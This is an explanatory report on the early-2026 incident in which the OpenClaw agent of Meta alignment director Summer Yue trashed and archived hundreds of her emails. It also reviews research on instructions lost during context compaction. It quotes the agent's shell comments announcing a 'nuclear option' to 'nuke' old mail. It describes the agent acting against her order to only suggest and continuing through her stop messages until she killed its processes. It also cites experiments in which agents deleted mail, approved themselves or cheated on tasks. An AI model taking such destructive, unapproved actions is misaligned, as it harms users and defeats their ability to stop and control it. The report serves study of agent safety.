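# OpenClaw inbox mass-deletion reports from early 2026

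## What OpenClaw is and how it handles email

OpenClaw is an open-source personal AI agent that people install on their own computers and direct through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. An agent is a language model running in a loop, where it issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command until it has nothing left to do. People use OpenClaw to work with files, web pages and calendars, and many also give it access to their email. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), reported that her OpenClaw agent had trashed and archived her email in bulk after she told it to wait for her approval. Her report is the best documented of several such reports from early that year.

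### Origin, names and growth

Peter Steinberger, a software developer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, dates its first commit (a recorded change to the code) to 25 November 2025.

The program went through several names in about two months, which Steinberger explained in a post on the OpenClaw blog. It began as "WhatsApp Relay" and then became Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's language model Claude, though outside accounts mostly use the longer form Clawdbot. After Anthropic's legal team asked him to reconsider, he switched to Moltbot, a name that came out of a brainstorm with users and referred to lobsters shedding their shells as they grow. He never found it easy to say, and at the end of January 2026 he settled on OpenClaw, this time after trademark searches. Posts and bug reports from that winter therefore use the names Clawdbot,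 Moltbot and OpenClaw for the same software.

OpenClaw spread very fast. When Steinberger announced its final name, he counted two million visitors in one week and more than 100,000 stars, which are public bookmarks on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. By 15 February, Willison noted, it had 196,000 stars, and 600 contributors had made 10,000 commits. These figures measure attention and programming activity. They don't show how many people ran OpenClaw, let alone connected it to a mailbox, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from a handful of bad reports. The code was also changing quickly, averaging more than a hundred commits a day over less than three months, so a description of how OpenClaw behaved in one week may not hold for the next.

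On 15 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open and independent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same day that the company would continue to support the project (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger said his next goal was to build an agent that "even my mum can use", and that this would take a lot more thought about safety. OpenClaw remained free through the following summer, and its August 2026 documentation stated that no AI lab owned it.

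### From the phone to the mailbox

OpenClaw runs on a computer called the host, which can be a laptop, a rented server or a small machine left on at home. Yue's was a Mac mini. The host runs the Gateway, a single long-running process that holds the connections to all the chat apps, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the Gateway routes incoming messages through an agent that, unlike an ordinary chatbot, can take real actions.

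An owner who is out might ask OpenClaw on WhatsApp to find the emails from the past week that need a reply.

1. WhatsApp delivers the message to the Gateway on the host.
2. OpenClaw sends the message to the language model, together with the earlier conversation and a set of standing instructions.
3. The model responds with a request to use a tool. For email the important tool is "exec", which runs a shell command, meaning a typed instruction of the kind a person would enter in a terminal window. Here the command might be `gog gmail search 'newer_than:7d' --max 10`.
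4. OpenClaw runs that command on the host. The program gog contacts Google's servers, searches the Gmail account and prints the matching conversations as text.
5. OpenClaw passes the text to the model, which either asks for another command or writes an answer. The Gateway posts the answer in the chat.

Steps three to five can repeat many times in response to one message from the owner. The exec tool runs commands of any kind, not just those for email. In notes on running OpenClaw, Willison (2026) reproduced an agent's own list of its tools, which included exec as a general tool for running commands, alongside tools for editing files and controlling a web browser. In principle, the model can do anything to a mailbox that a person could do by typing commands on that computer.

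The phone only sends messages and displays replies, while the work runs on the host. Locking the phone or closing the chat app does not stop a running command, and anything else the owner types reaches the Gateway as another message. OpenClaw also has more direct controls, including a command line, a Mac app and a browser dashboard. By default, these connect to the Gateway at a network address accessible only from the host. An owner can use them from elsewhere only after setting up a private network connection or an encrypted tunnel. Without that setup, an owner away from the host can only send it messages through a chat app such as WhatsApp.

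OpenClaw can display the agent's commands in the chat window as they run, which can hide this arrangement. The screenshot of Yue's conversation that Willison (2026) described shows gog commands between her messages, though the commands were running on the Mac mini.

### What the model has in view

A language model works only from the text it receives at each step, and its context window is the limit on how much text that can be. OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026) explains that chat messages and command results both count toward this limit. An agent that lists and reads a lot of email therefore uses up the space quickly.

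When a session runs short of space in the context window, OpenClaw performs compaction, which replaces the older part of the session with a summary.

A memory file is a text file on the host where the agent keeps notes and standing rules between sessions. OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026) describes a main file for lasting facts and a daily log, both in plain text that the owner can open and edit. According to the same page, the model "remembers" only what has been written to disk. In a later version of the OpenClaw documentation, the main file loads at the start of each session. An instruction that the owner gives in chat exists only in the conversation unless the agent or the owner writes it to a memory file.

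### The gog tool and its permissions

gog, in full gogcli, is a command-line program for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive and other Google services. Google has no part in it. Steinberger wrote this tool as well, and published it under his own GitHub account; gogcli's *Changelog* (2026) puts the first release at 12 December 2025, about two and a half weeks after OpenClaw's first commit.

To connect an account, the owner approves access once in a web browser. gog then stores a token, a kind of digital key, on the host and uses it for every later command. The feature list in the January README, the introductory manual of gogcli (2026), describes this as "authenticate once, use indefinitely". Google does not ask the owner again when the agent removes a message, because the original approval already covers that. By default, gog requests Gmail's broadest permission, which lets it read, send,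 relabel and permanently erase mail.

From 10 January 2026, owners could use a read-only setting in gog, under which Google's servers reject any attempt to make changes. This is a much firmer barrier than an instruction to the model, which works only as long as the model has the instruction in its context and follows it. An agent with read-only access can suggest which messages to delete, but the owner then has to delete them by hand or grant wider access.

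OpenClaw also gives the model a short guide to gog. In a copy that includes edits up to the end of January 2026 (OpenClaw, *gog*, 2025), the setup line requests ordinary Gmail access without the read-only option. Most of the rest is sample commands for searching, drafting and sending. The guide's only rule about asking first is to confirm before sending mail or creating calendar events. It has no such rule or sample command for archiving, trashing or deleting mail. A model can still find those commands, because gog prints a full list of its functions on request. Whether the agent checked with its owner before removing mail therefore depended on the model's general behavior and on what the owner had told it.

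Some of gog's commands change one conversation at a time. Others act on every message that a search returns, so a short command such as `gog gmail batch delete --query 'from:spam@example.com'` can delete a lot of mail. Since late December 2025, gog's destructive commands had asked for confirmation at the terminal or, when nobody was there to answer, required the `--force` flag. This is a sensible check against careless scripts, but it is weaker against an agent because a model that writes its own commands can add the flag itself.

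By July 2026, gogcli offered rules that allow or forbid particular commands, trial runs that only print a plan, and builds with a fixed safety profile. Users had fewer of these options in February.

### Archiving, trashing and permanent deletion

An agent can take a message out of a Gmail inbox in three ways, and only one of them destroys it at once.

Archiving is the mildest option. The message leaves the inbox but stays in the account indefinitely, and it returns to the inbox if somebody replies. According to Google's *Archive Gmail messages*, the owner can find it under "All mail" or by searching for `in:archive`. gog archives a conversation by removing its INBOX label. A mass archiving can still be a nuisance to undo, because the same search also brings up everything the owner archived on purpose in earlier years, and somebody has to tell the two apart.

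Gmail's ordinary "Delete" button moves a message to the trash. According to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*, the message stays there for 30 days, during which the owner can move it back to the inbox or elsewhere. Gmail then deletes it permanently, and the owner can no longer recover it. The owner, or an agent working in a browser, can shorten this period by emptying the trash. If the account belongs to an organisation rather than a private user, an administrator can restore mail for another 25 days after the first 30, according to Google's guidance for administrators.

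Gmail's website lets people permanently delete only messages that are already in the trash or spam folder, but software using the Gmail API can permanently delete any message without moving it to the trash first. Google's *Method* page on the delete operation warns that deletion is immediate and cannot be undone, and recommends that programmers use the trash operation instead. Permanent deletion requires full access to the mailbox, which gog requests by default.

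Deleting a message on Gmail's website moves it to the trash, where it can be recovered for a month, while deleting it through the Gmail API removes it permanently. gog's January manual lists `batch delete` without specifying which of these it does; the July 2026 manual describes the command as permanent and recommends a separate trash command. When a user reports that an agent "deleted" an inbox, the messages may therefore be easy to restore or permanently lost. Finding out which requires checking the commands the agent ran or looking in the trash folder.

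## What Summer Yue reported, step by step

Yue described the incident on X in late February 2026, in an opening post with screenshots and in later follow-ups and replies. The screenshots show two conversations with her agent, one while it was removing her mail and one after she had stopped it. Willison copied out the two main posts and described the first conversation in enough detail to establish the order of most of its messages. News outlets reproduced her replies and the second conversation, but some added details that the posts they quote do not support.

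### Yue and her toy inbox

According to Çıtak's *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (2026), Yue came to Meta through the hiring deal that put Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Headlines tended to overstate her rank. Landymore's headline, *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, is an example, though the article describes her as a director in one of Meta's labs.

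The agent and the mailbox seem to have been her own. She wrote of "my Mac mini" and "my real inbox", and both Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* and LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* describe the account as personal. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* refers to her "professional correspondence", but none of the posts it reproduces mentions work mail. Landymore reports that Meta had also barred employees from using OpenClaw on work machines, a ban Çıtak dates to mid-February.

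Before Yue let the agent into this account, she had tried the same routine on what she called her toy inbox, a smaller mailbox with nothing important in it. She said the workflow had been running there for weeks and working well. LatestLY reported that it had worked "flawlessly", which is more than she claimed. She didn't say how large the toy inbox was, how often the agent made suggestions there, or whether it ever came close to acting without permission.

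In a follow-up that Landymore quotes in part, Yue explained that the agent had "gained" her "trust" during the trial on unimportant mail. When Michael Kove, a software developer, asked on X whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose or had made a rookie mistake, she replied "Rookie mistake tbh" and said that she had become overconfident. "Real inboxes hit different," she added. For weeks she had tested whether the agent would wait for her during a small job. Her real inbox was, in her words, "too huge", and she could not have learned from the toy inbox how the agent would behave during a much longer job.

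### The approval instruction

In her opening post, Yue summarized her instruction to the agent as "confirm before acting". In a follow-up, she quoted the actual message, which began "Check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete" and then said "don't action until I tell you to."

The first half of the instruction sets a task that requires only reading. The second half withholds permission to act, and it covers archiving as well as deletion, with no time limit and no exception for obvious junk. This is a little stricter than the shorthand "confirm before acting", under which an agent might ask each time it wanted to remove something. This agent had to make its suggestions and then do nothing until Yue told it to proceed. If it had complied, she would have seen only some searches and a list of proposals in the chat.

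The word "too" suggests that the agent already had other mailboxes to deal with. Tom's Hardware reports that it was archiving old mail from some of her other accounts when she added this one. The article does not quote a post for that detail, but the commands in the screenshot fit it, since they set more than one account address. If the detail is right, the agent was allowed to archive mail in the earlier accounts but only to make suggestions about the new one, all in the same session. One sentence in the chat set that limit, and a model working through a long list of similar commands could lose track of it more easily than a person would.

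Yue had taken one other precaution. Another X user suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive, meaning to act without waiting for a request. She replied that she had already gone through the "md files", the plain-text files where OpenClaw keeps such instructions, and deleted every such line she could find. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces this reply. She ended it less confidently than her main posts. She wrote that perhaps she had missed something, and "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

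She was much more certain in the follow-up that contains the instruction. There she wrote that the size of the real inbox had triggered compaction and that the agent had lost her instruction in the process. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) later tested this explanation in a mock mailbox. Most outlets repeated her explanation as established fact and left out the reply in which she expressed doubt.

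### What the visible commands would do

Landymore writes that Yue gave her instruction by WhatsApp, and Willison describes the screenshot as showing WhatsApp or something similar. The entries marked "Exec" between Yue's messages are the agent's shell commands.

Several of the most quoted lines in these entries begin with "#", which marks a comment in a shell. The shell ignores everything after it on the line. Programmers use comments to explain the next few commands, and language models do too. The commands around the comments in the screenshot removed the mail, but Willison's description preserves few of them. The comments therefore show what the agent was trying to do, but not exactly how it did it.

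The screenshot shows a log of the agent's work, with Yue's messages appearing between the entries. The entries were not replies to her, but Landymore presents them that way, with phrases such as "it said, blowing her off". This makes the episode read like an argument in which the agent heard each order and defied it.

The mildest of the visible commands, `gog gmail search 'in:inbox' --max 20 -a`, is a search that returns up to 20 conversations currently in the inbox. The `-a` most likely introduces the account address, which gray blocks hide in the image. This command was within her instruction, because a search changes nothing in the mailbox and an agent has to look at mail before suggesting what to do with it.

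Other entries set a variable called ACCT to an email address, so that later commands can use that name instead of repeating the address. This is also harmless, but it determines which account the next command will change.

In the next comment, the agent had stopped making suggestions and announced a "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", except what was "already in my keep list". A single Gmail search, `in:inbox before:2026/02/15`, finds every older conversation still in the inbox, including those from years earlier. The keep list was apparently the agent's own record of mail worth saving, which suggests that it had already done some sorting. The quoted material doesn't show what was on the list or whether Yue had ever seen it.

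Yue had asked the agent to pick out messages to remove. Under the "nuclear option", it would instead trash everything before the cutoff except the messages it had put on the keep list. That included any messages it had not yet read, or had read and failed to list. In a very large mailbox, those could be most of the mail.

A further comment reads "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it". The word "remaining" implies that an earlier command had already removed some mail and that the agent was now going back for the rest. "Nuke" could mean either moving the mail to the trash, as before, or deleting it permanently, which gog also had permission to do by default.

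The last of the quoted comments is "Keep looping until we clear everything old". A loop is a set of commands that repeats until some condition is met. Searches return their results in batches, as the limit of 20 in the earlier command shows, so one search and one removal would not empty a large inbox. A loop gets around this in three steps:

1. Search for conversations older than the cutoff.
2. Remove the ones that the search returned.
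3. Search again, and stop only when nothing old is left.

With batches of 20, removing 200 conversations would take ten passes through the loop. If the agent wrote the loop as a single shell command, as the comment suggests, the host could run all ten passes without returning to the model between them.

### Four messages in three minutes

Willison's description gives the timestamps on all four of Yue's messages but no times for the commands. The order of the commands relative to her messages comes from Landymore, who quotes the comments and her replies in sequence but omits her first message and merges the second and third. The right-hand column below is therefore less exact than the other two.

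| Time | Yue's message | What the agent was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | Running commands in the mailbox |
| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" | It had announced the "nuclear option" |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" | It went on to fetch and "nuke" the remaining old mail |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" | It had announced the loop that would clear everything old |

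The first message is a question that sounds as if Yue had just noticed unexpected activity. Three orders to stop followed, about a minute apart, each blunter than the last. (Tom's Hardware counts only two, perhaps because "Do not do that" doesn't contain the word "stop".) PC Gamer pointed out that none of the orders was just the word "stop". An X user told Yue that sending that word alone would have aborted the run.

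Yue protested for three minutes, but it is unclear how long she was losing mail. Removal may have begun before 6:00, since something had already prompted her question, and it continued for an unknown time after 6:03.

"I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote. She had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK reported that she sprinted across her home, but she did not say in the quoted posts where she was or how far she had to go. In a later message to the agent, she wrote that it did not stop "until I killed all the processes on the host". A process is a running program, and killing it means making the operating system end it at once, finished or not. Ending the Gateway would cut the model off from the computer, but a shell command that the agent had already started can be a separate process and may keep running. A person in a hurry therefore has good reason to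 kill them all.

This prevented further removals but did not restore anything already removed. It is unknown whether the loop had already finished when she got there.

### Sunday or Monday

Embedded copies of Yue's opening post are dated Monday, 23 February 2026, but Landymore wrote that she posted it on Sunday. Both dates are correct because she posted around midnight in the United States.

The post's address reveals exactly when it was posted, because every post on X has an ID number that contains a timestamp. Without its last 22 binary digits, the ID is a count of milliseconds from a fixed moment in November 2010. The ID in the link Willison gave in *Quoting Summer Yue* (2026) corresponds to 07:33:58 UTC on Monday 23 February, which was 11:33 PM on Sunday the 22nd in California. Willison published his entry, with the quotation and the description of the screenshot, about five and a half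 hours later.

In the posts that the press reproduced, Yue did not say which day the agent removed the mail. The chat messages in Willison's description have clock times but no date. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harm and near-harm involving AI, dates the incident to 23 February, but that looks like the date of the post. If Yue's phone was set to any US time zone, 6 PM on the 23rd was still many hours away when she published the screenshots, so the event happened on the 22nd at the latest.

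The agent's cutoff also gives a rough earliest date. The agent would have had little reason to trash everything "older than Feb 15" before that date, so the incident probably happened between 15 and 22 February. The 22nd is the most natural guess because it is exactly one week after the 15th, and an agent might choose a week as the cutoff for old email. If that is right and Yue was on Pacific time, she posted about five and a half hours after her last order to stop. But this is an inference from one comment in a script. Krebs on Security (2026) dated her account only to "late February".

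### The agent's admission and its new rule

After killing the processes, Yue restarted the agent and asked it what had happened. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* prints her message and most of the reply. She reminded the agent that she had told it "to not action on anything until I approve", asked whether it remembered that, and said it seemed to have been deleting her emails without approval.

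"Yes, I remember. And I violated it," the agent replied. It told her she was right to be upset. "I bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", it wrote, adding that it had done so without first showing her the plan or getting her OK. It said this was wrong and had directly broken her rule.

The first part of this reply, "Yes, I remember", is weak evidence about what the model had in its context window at six o'clock, though LatestLY took it to mean that the agent had knowingly broken the rule while it worked. Yue's question repeated the instruction in full, so the rule was in the context window when the model answered, whether or not it had been there an hour earlier. Language models also tend to agree with a user's accusations. The reply therefore does not refute Yue's statement that the instruction had been lost.

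Other parts of the reply are stronger evidence because her question did not supply them. She had mentioned only "deleting", but the agent distinguished between trashing and archiving and put the number in the hundreds. It may have taken both details from the record of its earlier commands, which would make them fairly reliable, or it may have produced a plausible summary from partial information. There is no way to tell without the full log.

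The agent also reported that it had written the incident into its memory file as a "hard rule" to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then execute. "I'm sorry," it concluded. "It won't happen again." According to LatestLY, the rule covered calendars, messages and other outside services as well as email. Tom's Hardware identifies the file as MEMORY.md, OpenClaw's main file for lasting facts.

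The message that The Daily Star prints contains no request for such a rule, so the agent appears to have added it unprompted. In the memory file the rule would survive compaction, but it did not change the agent's access to the Gmail account, and the same commands would have worked the next day. The promise that it would not happen again relied only on the model's reading of that file.

Çıtak gives a different order of events, in which the agent recognized its error after deleting more than 200 emails, wrote the new rule, and "then proceeded to stop its destructive activity". This contradicts Yue's message to the agent, in which she wrote that it had not stopped until she killed the processes. The agent apologized after that.

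### How many emails, and what became of them

The best available figure for the number of affected emails is "hundreds", which comes from the agent. Yue gave no count of her own in the posts that the press reproduced. The outlets also do not describe any screenshot of the mailbox or its trash folder, taken after the event, that would have allowed a count.

Çıtak gives a more precise figure, 200 or more, in both the headline and text of an article published on 24 February, but cites no source. The figure is compatible with "hundreds" and may well be right. However, the agent said it had trashed *and archived* hundreds of emails, whereas Çıtak describes them all as deleted, which makes the loss sound worse than it does in the agent's account.

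Retellings vary in other ways too. IBTimes UK reports that "thousands of messages" vanished as Yue watched, which no quoted post supports. LatestLY's headline says the agent deleted her entire inbox, perhaps an expansion of Yue's joke about watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox". The plan in the comments was narrower, sparing anything from 15 February onward and anything on the keep list. The AI Incident Database understates the event by saying that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, though the agent itself said it had deleted many of them.

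Yue is not known to have said whether she recovered the mail. In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Ahmed (2026) mentioned "a few lost emails" on 5 March in a closing remark about accountability, but did not report what Yue had found in her account. Windows Central wrote that Yue managed to "salvage the situation" by killing the processes, which refers to stopping the agent, not restoring messages.

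Her chances of recovering the messages were probably good. Both the "nuclear option" comment and the agent's later summary use the word "trash", and Gmail keeps trashed mail for 30 days. If the agent removed the messages on 22 February, she had until about 24 March to move them back. The archived messages had never left the account. Only the command behind "nuke it" might have deleted messages permanently, and no published screenshot is known to show that command.

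## How the instruction to wait may have been lost

Yue blamed compaction for the loss of her instruction to wait. She could have seen the compaction happen, because OpenClaw announces it in the chat when verbose mode is on, and the shell commands visible in her chat suggest that she had it on. It is harder to see whether the instruction was missing afterwards, because that depends on a summary that OpenClaw writes to a file on the host.

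### How OpenClaw compacted a session

OpenClaw leaves most of this work to Pi, an open-source coding agent built into it. A late February 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Session Management Deep Dive* describes two triggers.

The ordinary trigger is a threshold. After a completed turn, Pi checks how many tokens the session takes up. (Tokens here are the word-pieces in which a model reads text, not the digital keys that gog stores.) It compacts the session if

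tokens in use > context window − reserve

The reserve leaves room for the model's next response. Pi's default is 16,384 tokens, which OpenClaw raises to at least 20,000. With a 200,000-token window, compaction is therefore due at 180,000 tokens.

The other trigger is an overflow. If the model rejects a request because it is too long, Pi compacts the session and tries again.

A turn lasts from one user message to the next, however many commands the agent runs in between, so an agent can read a whole mailbox in one turn. According to *Pi Coding Agent* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026), an analysis of Pi's code as of 4 March, Pi checks the threshold at the end of the agent's run. A long mailbox job could therefore pass the threshold unchecked and hit the hard limit partway through. OpenClaw's *Compaction* (2026) notes that the program may then retry the original request with the compacted context.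 The agent would carry on without a new message from its owner. This would fit Yue's screenshot, in which her first message asks what is going on.

The compaction has four steps, according to Pi's *Compaction & Branch Summarization*, which documents a somewhat later version:

1. Pi goes back from the newest message, adding up tokens, until it reaches about 20,000. It keeps everything after that point word for word.
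2. It converts the older messages to plain text and sends them to a language model with a request for a summary.
3. It adds the summary to the session's transcript, a file on the host.
4. It reloads the session. From then on the model receives its standing instructions, the summary and the recent messages.

The older messages remain in the transcript, but the model no longer receives them. Age alone determines which messages Pi keeps sending, so an instruction given at the start of a long job soon reaches the model only if the summary includes it.

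Pi's summary format, as reproduced by sam-saffron-jarvis, has a "Constraints & Preferences" heading where the summarizing model should list any requirements the user mentioned. Later compactions use a second prompt, under which the model should preserve everything in the previous summary but may remove whatever is "no longer relevant".

When one turn is too long to keep whole, Pi cuts it in the middle and uses a different prompt to summarize the beginning separately, under the headings "Original Request", "Early Progress" and "Context for Suffix". There is no heading for constraints, and the summary can be only half as long as usual. If Yue's agent went through her mailbox in a single turn, Pi would have used this prompt to summarize her message. A careful model would copy the whole message under "Original Request", but a less careful one might write only that she wanted old mail cleared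 out of the inbox and omit her instruction to wait.

OpenClaw also has its own summarizing code. *Compaction Internals Deep Dive*, a third-party analysis, describes a function that splits a long history into parts, summarizes each one and then merges the summaries, so an instruction is kept only if it is included in both rounds. Another function drops the oldest parts of the history until the rest fits into half the context window, but it returns the dropped messages so that other code can still use them. Which code ran in Yue's session depends on her version and settings.

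OpenClaw has a milder way of saving space, called session pruning, which trims old command results but not the user's messages. It therefore cannot have removed her instruction.

### What OpenClaw wrote to files first

Shortly before compaction, OpenClaw gives the model an extra turn, hidden from the owner, called a memory flush. Under the default prompt, which begins "Session nearing compaction. Store durable memories now.", the model should write any lasting notes to a daily log, or reply with a code word if it has nothing to store. The flush is due 4,000 tokens before the compaction threshold, so in a 200,000-token window it is due at 176,000 tokens.

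The flush could have preserved Yue's instruction to wait, but only if the model treated it as a lasting note. The model may not have done so, because the instruction applied to one mailbox on one evening.

Even if the instruction to wait was saved, the model might not have seen it again. Clawdbot's memory guide assigned preferences and decisions to the main memory file, MEMORY.md, and running notes to the daily log, but the flush prompt directed the model to save everything in the daily log. According to an appendix on OpenClaw's memory in the research paper *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw automatically inserts MEMORY.md into private sessions, but the daily log seems to reach the model only if the agent follows an instruction to open it.

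The flush was also unreliable that winter. *ClawVM* (2026), a paper on memory management for agents, cites one bug report that OpenClaw timed the flush with outdated token counts and could skip it, and another that agents overwrote their existing memory files during the flush. According to OpenClaw's release notes, a mid-February release fixed an error that had put the wrong year in the names of the daily logs. Users had noticed the results before Yue did. *ClawVM* also lists a Reddit post of 13 February titled "Your agent forgets everything after compaction".

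Rules in the standing files were less likely to be lost than instructions given in the chat. OpenClaw's code change *fix(security): remove post-compaction audit injection message* mentions that the program refreshes the model's context from AGENTS.md, the file of working rules, after a compaction. It is unclear whether Yue's version already did this, but it would not have preserved her order, which she gave in the chat. OpenClaw's memory documentation advised owners to ask the bot to write anything they wanted it to remember into memory, and Yue is not known to have done so before the incident.

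### How many emails fill the window

The following numbers are illustrative. Yue did not give the size of either mailbox or name her model.

Suppose the model has a window of 200,000 tokens, and the standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 20,000. Compaction is due at 180,000, which leaves 160,000 for mail. At 400 tokens per email, the agent can read 400 emails before the first compaction. (In the mock mailbox described below, an email averaged about 340 tokens.)

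| | Toy inbox | Large inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 50 | 5,000 |
| Tokens of mail | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Compactions while reading all of it | None | About 14 |
| The order to wait at the end | Still there, word for word | There only if every summary repeated it |

At the first compaction in the large inbox, Pi keeps the most recent 20,000 tokens word for word, which cover the latest 50 emails. The instruction to wait is 160,000 tokens back, so it is not in that portion. After compaction, the session holds the standing instructions, a summary of perhaps 1,000 tokens and those 50 emails, which leaves room for about 350 more emails before the next compaction.

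The result depends on how the agent reads the inbox and when compaction runs. If the agent lists only senders, subjects and dates, at 50 tokens per conversation, 3,200 conversations fit before the first compaction. An inbox of 5,000 then triggers only one compaction, but that is enough to lose an instruction. If the agent does everything in a single turn and compaction runs only when the context overflows, it reads 450 full emails before the first compaction instead of 400.

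In this example, the toy inbox never comes close to the limit. Repeating the job for weeks would not change that, because OpenClaw by default starts a new session with the first message after 4 a.m., so mail from earlier days does not accumulate. Yue's trial could have gone perfectly every day without testing whether compaction would preserve her instruction to wait.

### Experiments on lost instructions

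The closest thing to a re-enactment is the mailbox test in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Researchers gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens). They asked it to suggest what to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the session passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it with Pi's prompt. They did this 20 times and continued each compacted session five times with a neutral phrase such as "Continue."

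The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted mail in 30 of the 100 continuations. It did so in 28 of the 75 continuations whose summaries had lost the order (37%), and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries had kept it (8%). These percentages are less reliable than the number of continuations suggests, because they rest on only 20 summaries, five of which kept the order.

In 47 of the 75 continuations without the order, the agent still deleted nothing. Yue had asked for suggestions, so an agent that forgot only "don't action until I tell you to" would still have had no reason to delete anything. For her explanation to hold, the summary or something else in the session must also have changed the task from suggesting to deleting. In one session in the paper, the summary dropped the order and described the task as deleting promotional mail and spam, and the agent then deleted ten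 emails.

The test differs from Yue's case. Its agent resumed from the summary alone, without the recent messages that OpenClaw keeps. The test counted a single deletion as a violation, whereas Yue's agent reported removing hundreds of messages. The model tested, gpt-oss-120b, may not resemble the one she used.

The same researchers tested 15 other standing instructions in long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. On average, the summaries preserved 17% of them. In the tool-using sessions, the better summarizers kept around 90% of instructions when the session was 10,000 tokens long and far fewer at 100,000. The summaries stayed under 900 tokens even as the sessions grew, so they had to leave out more. Instructions given early were also lost more often. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, 36% survived from the start of a 100,000-token session and 80% from the end. Yue's order came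 before all the mail in her real inbox, which made it more likely to be lost.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran 1,323 short simulated sessions with seven models. In each session, the agent had a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later received a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was in view, but after compaction the models broke it in 30% of sessions, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. In the sessions that Chen had another model check, the agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 38% of those it had omitted.

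Chen also swapped the summaries between models. How often the rules were broken depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of sessions when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's.

Chen also found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules against ordinary office tasks, but by only 6 points for rules against things like leaking secrets, which models tend to refuse anyway. Archiving old newsletters is an ordinary office task, so without Yue's order, nothing in a model's training would keep it from going ahead. However, Chen set a tight word limit on the summaries, which makes lost instructions more likely than in normal use.

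*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models also lose instructions in long programming tasks. Each task had three rules against cheating, and the summarizing prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex still left out 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The losses grew from about one missing rule after the first compaction to about two after the tenth, because each summary drew on the one before.

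Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent, containing 269 instructions. Compaction preserved 81% of the instructions overall. It lost 6% of those about which features to build, but 37% of those about what the agent should leave alone. "Don't action until I tell you to" is an instruction of the second kind. The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions.

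These studies make Yue's explanation plausible, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a 2026 survey, treats "instruction amnesia via context compression" as a known type of failure. But the studies cannot show how likely it is in her case, because the rates they report range from almost 0% to almost 100% depending on the model.

### Rival explanations

Yue did not rule out that she had missed a "be proactive" instruction when she removed such instructions from the standing files. OpenClaw loads those files from disk, but her order to wait existed only in the chat, so after a compaction the model might have had the leftover instruction without the order. On its own, though, a general instruction to be proactive is a weak explanation, because her order was more specific and more recent, and most models would follow it while both were in context.

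TechCrunch suggested that the agent had fallen back on what it was used to doing in the toy inbox. A language model does not form habits from one session to the next, so any such routine would have to be in text the model received, such as a memory file, a summary or earlier messages. Yue said the routine in the toy inbox was also to make suggestions and wait, so falling back on it should have produced more suggestions. The idea is more plausible if the routine came from her other email accounts. If the agent was already archiving mail there with permission, as Tom's Hardware reported, a summary could have recorded "archive old mail" as the goal for all the accounts. That would explain why the agent went from suggesting to removing, which the loss of the instruction to wait does not explain by itself.

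The last possibility is that the model still had the order and did not follow it. *Lost in Context Compaction* reports that even when the order was repeated right after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 continuations. In one, it wrote something resembling an approval itself and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails. The agents that Salle and colleagues studied began to cheat before the first compaction, while all the rules were still in their context. Chen also cites work by Gamage, who found that models become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation gets longer, even without compaction. In Chen's own check, GLM-5.1 kept to its rule in an uncompacted session, but that session used only 5,900 tokens, a small fraction of what Yue's inbox would have produced.

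In the screenshot, the agent still referred to its keep list when it announced the "nuclear option", which fits Yue's explanation well. Whatever preserved that list, whether a summary, a file or the recent messages, apparently omitted or weakened the instruction to wait. Salle and colleagues found the same pattern, in which a record of progress survives but prohibitions are lost. However, a model that still had the instruction but continued sorting without following it would have produced the same comment.

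Compaction remains the most likely main cause. Yue was in a position to see that it happened, the size of the job is consistent with it, and agents in the closest experiment broke the order only after compaction. The leftover instructions and the other accounts more likely pushed the agent towards deletion once the order was gone than acted as separate causes. Still, the case for compaction is circumstantial, and there is a serious possibility that the model overlooked an order it still had.

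### What "Yes, I remember" can show

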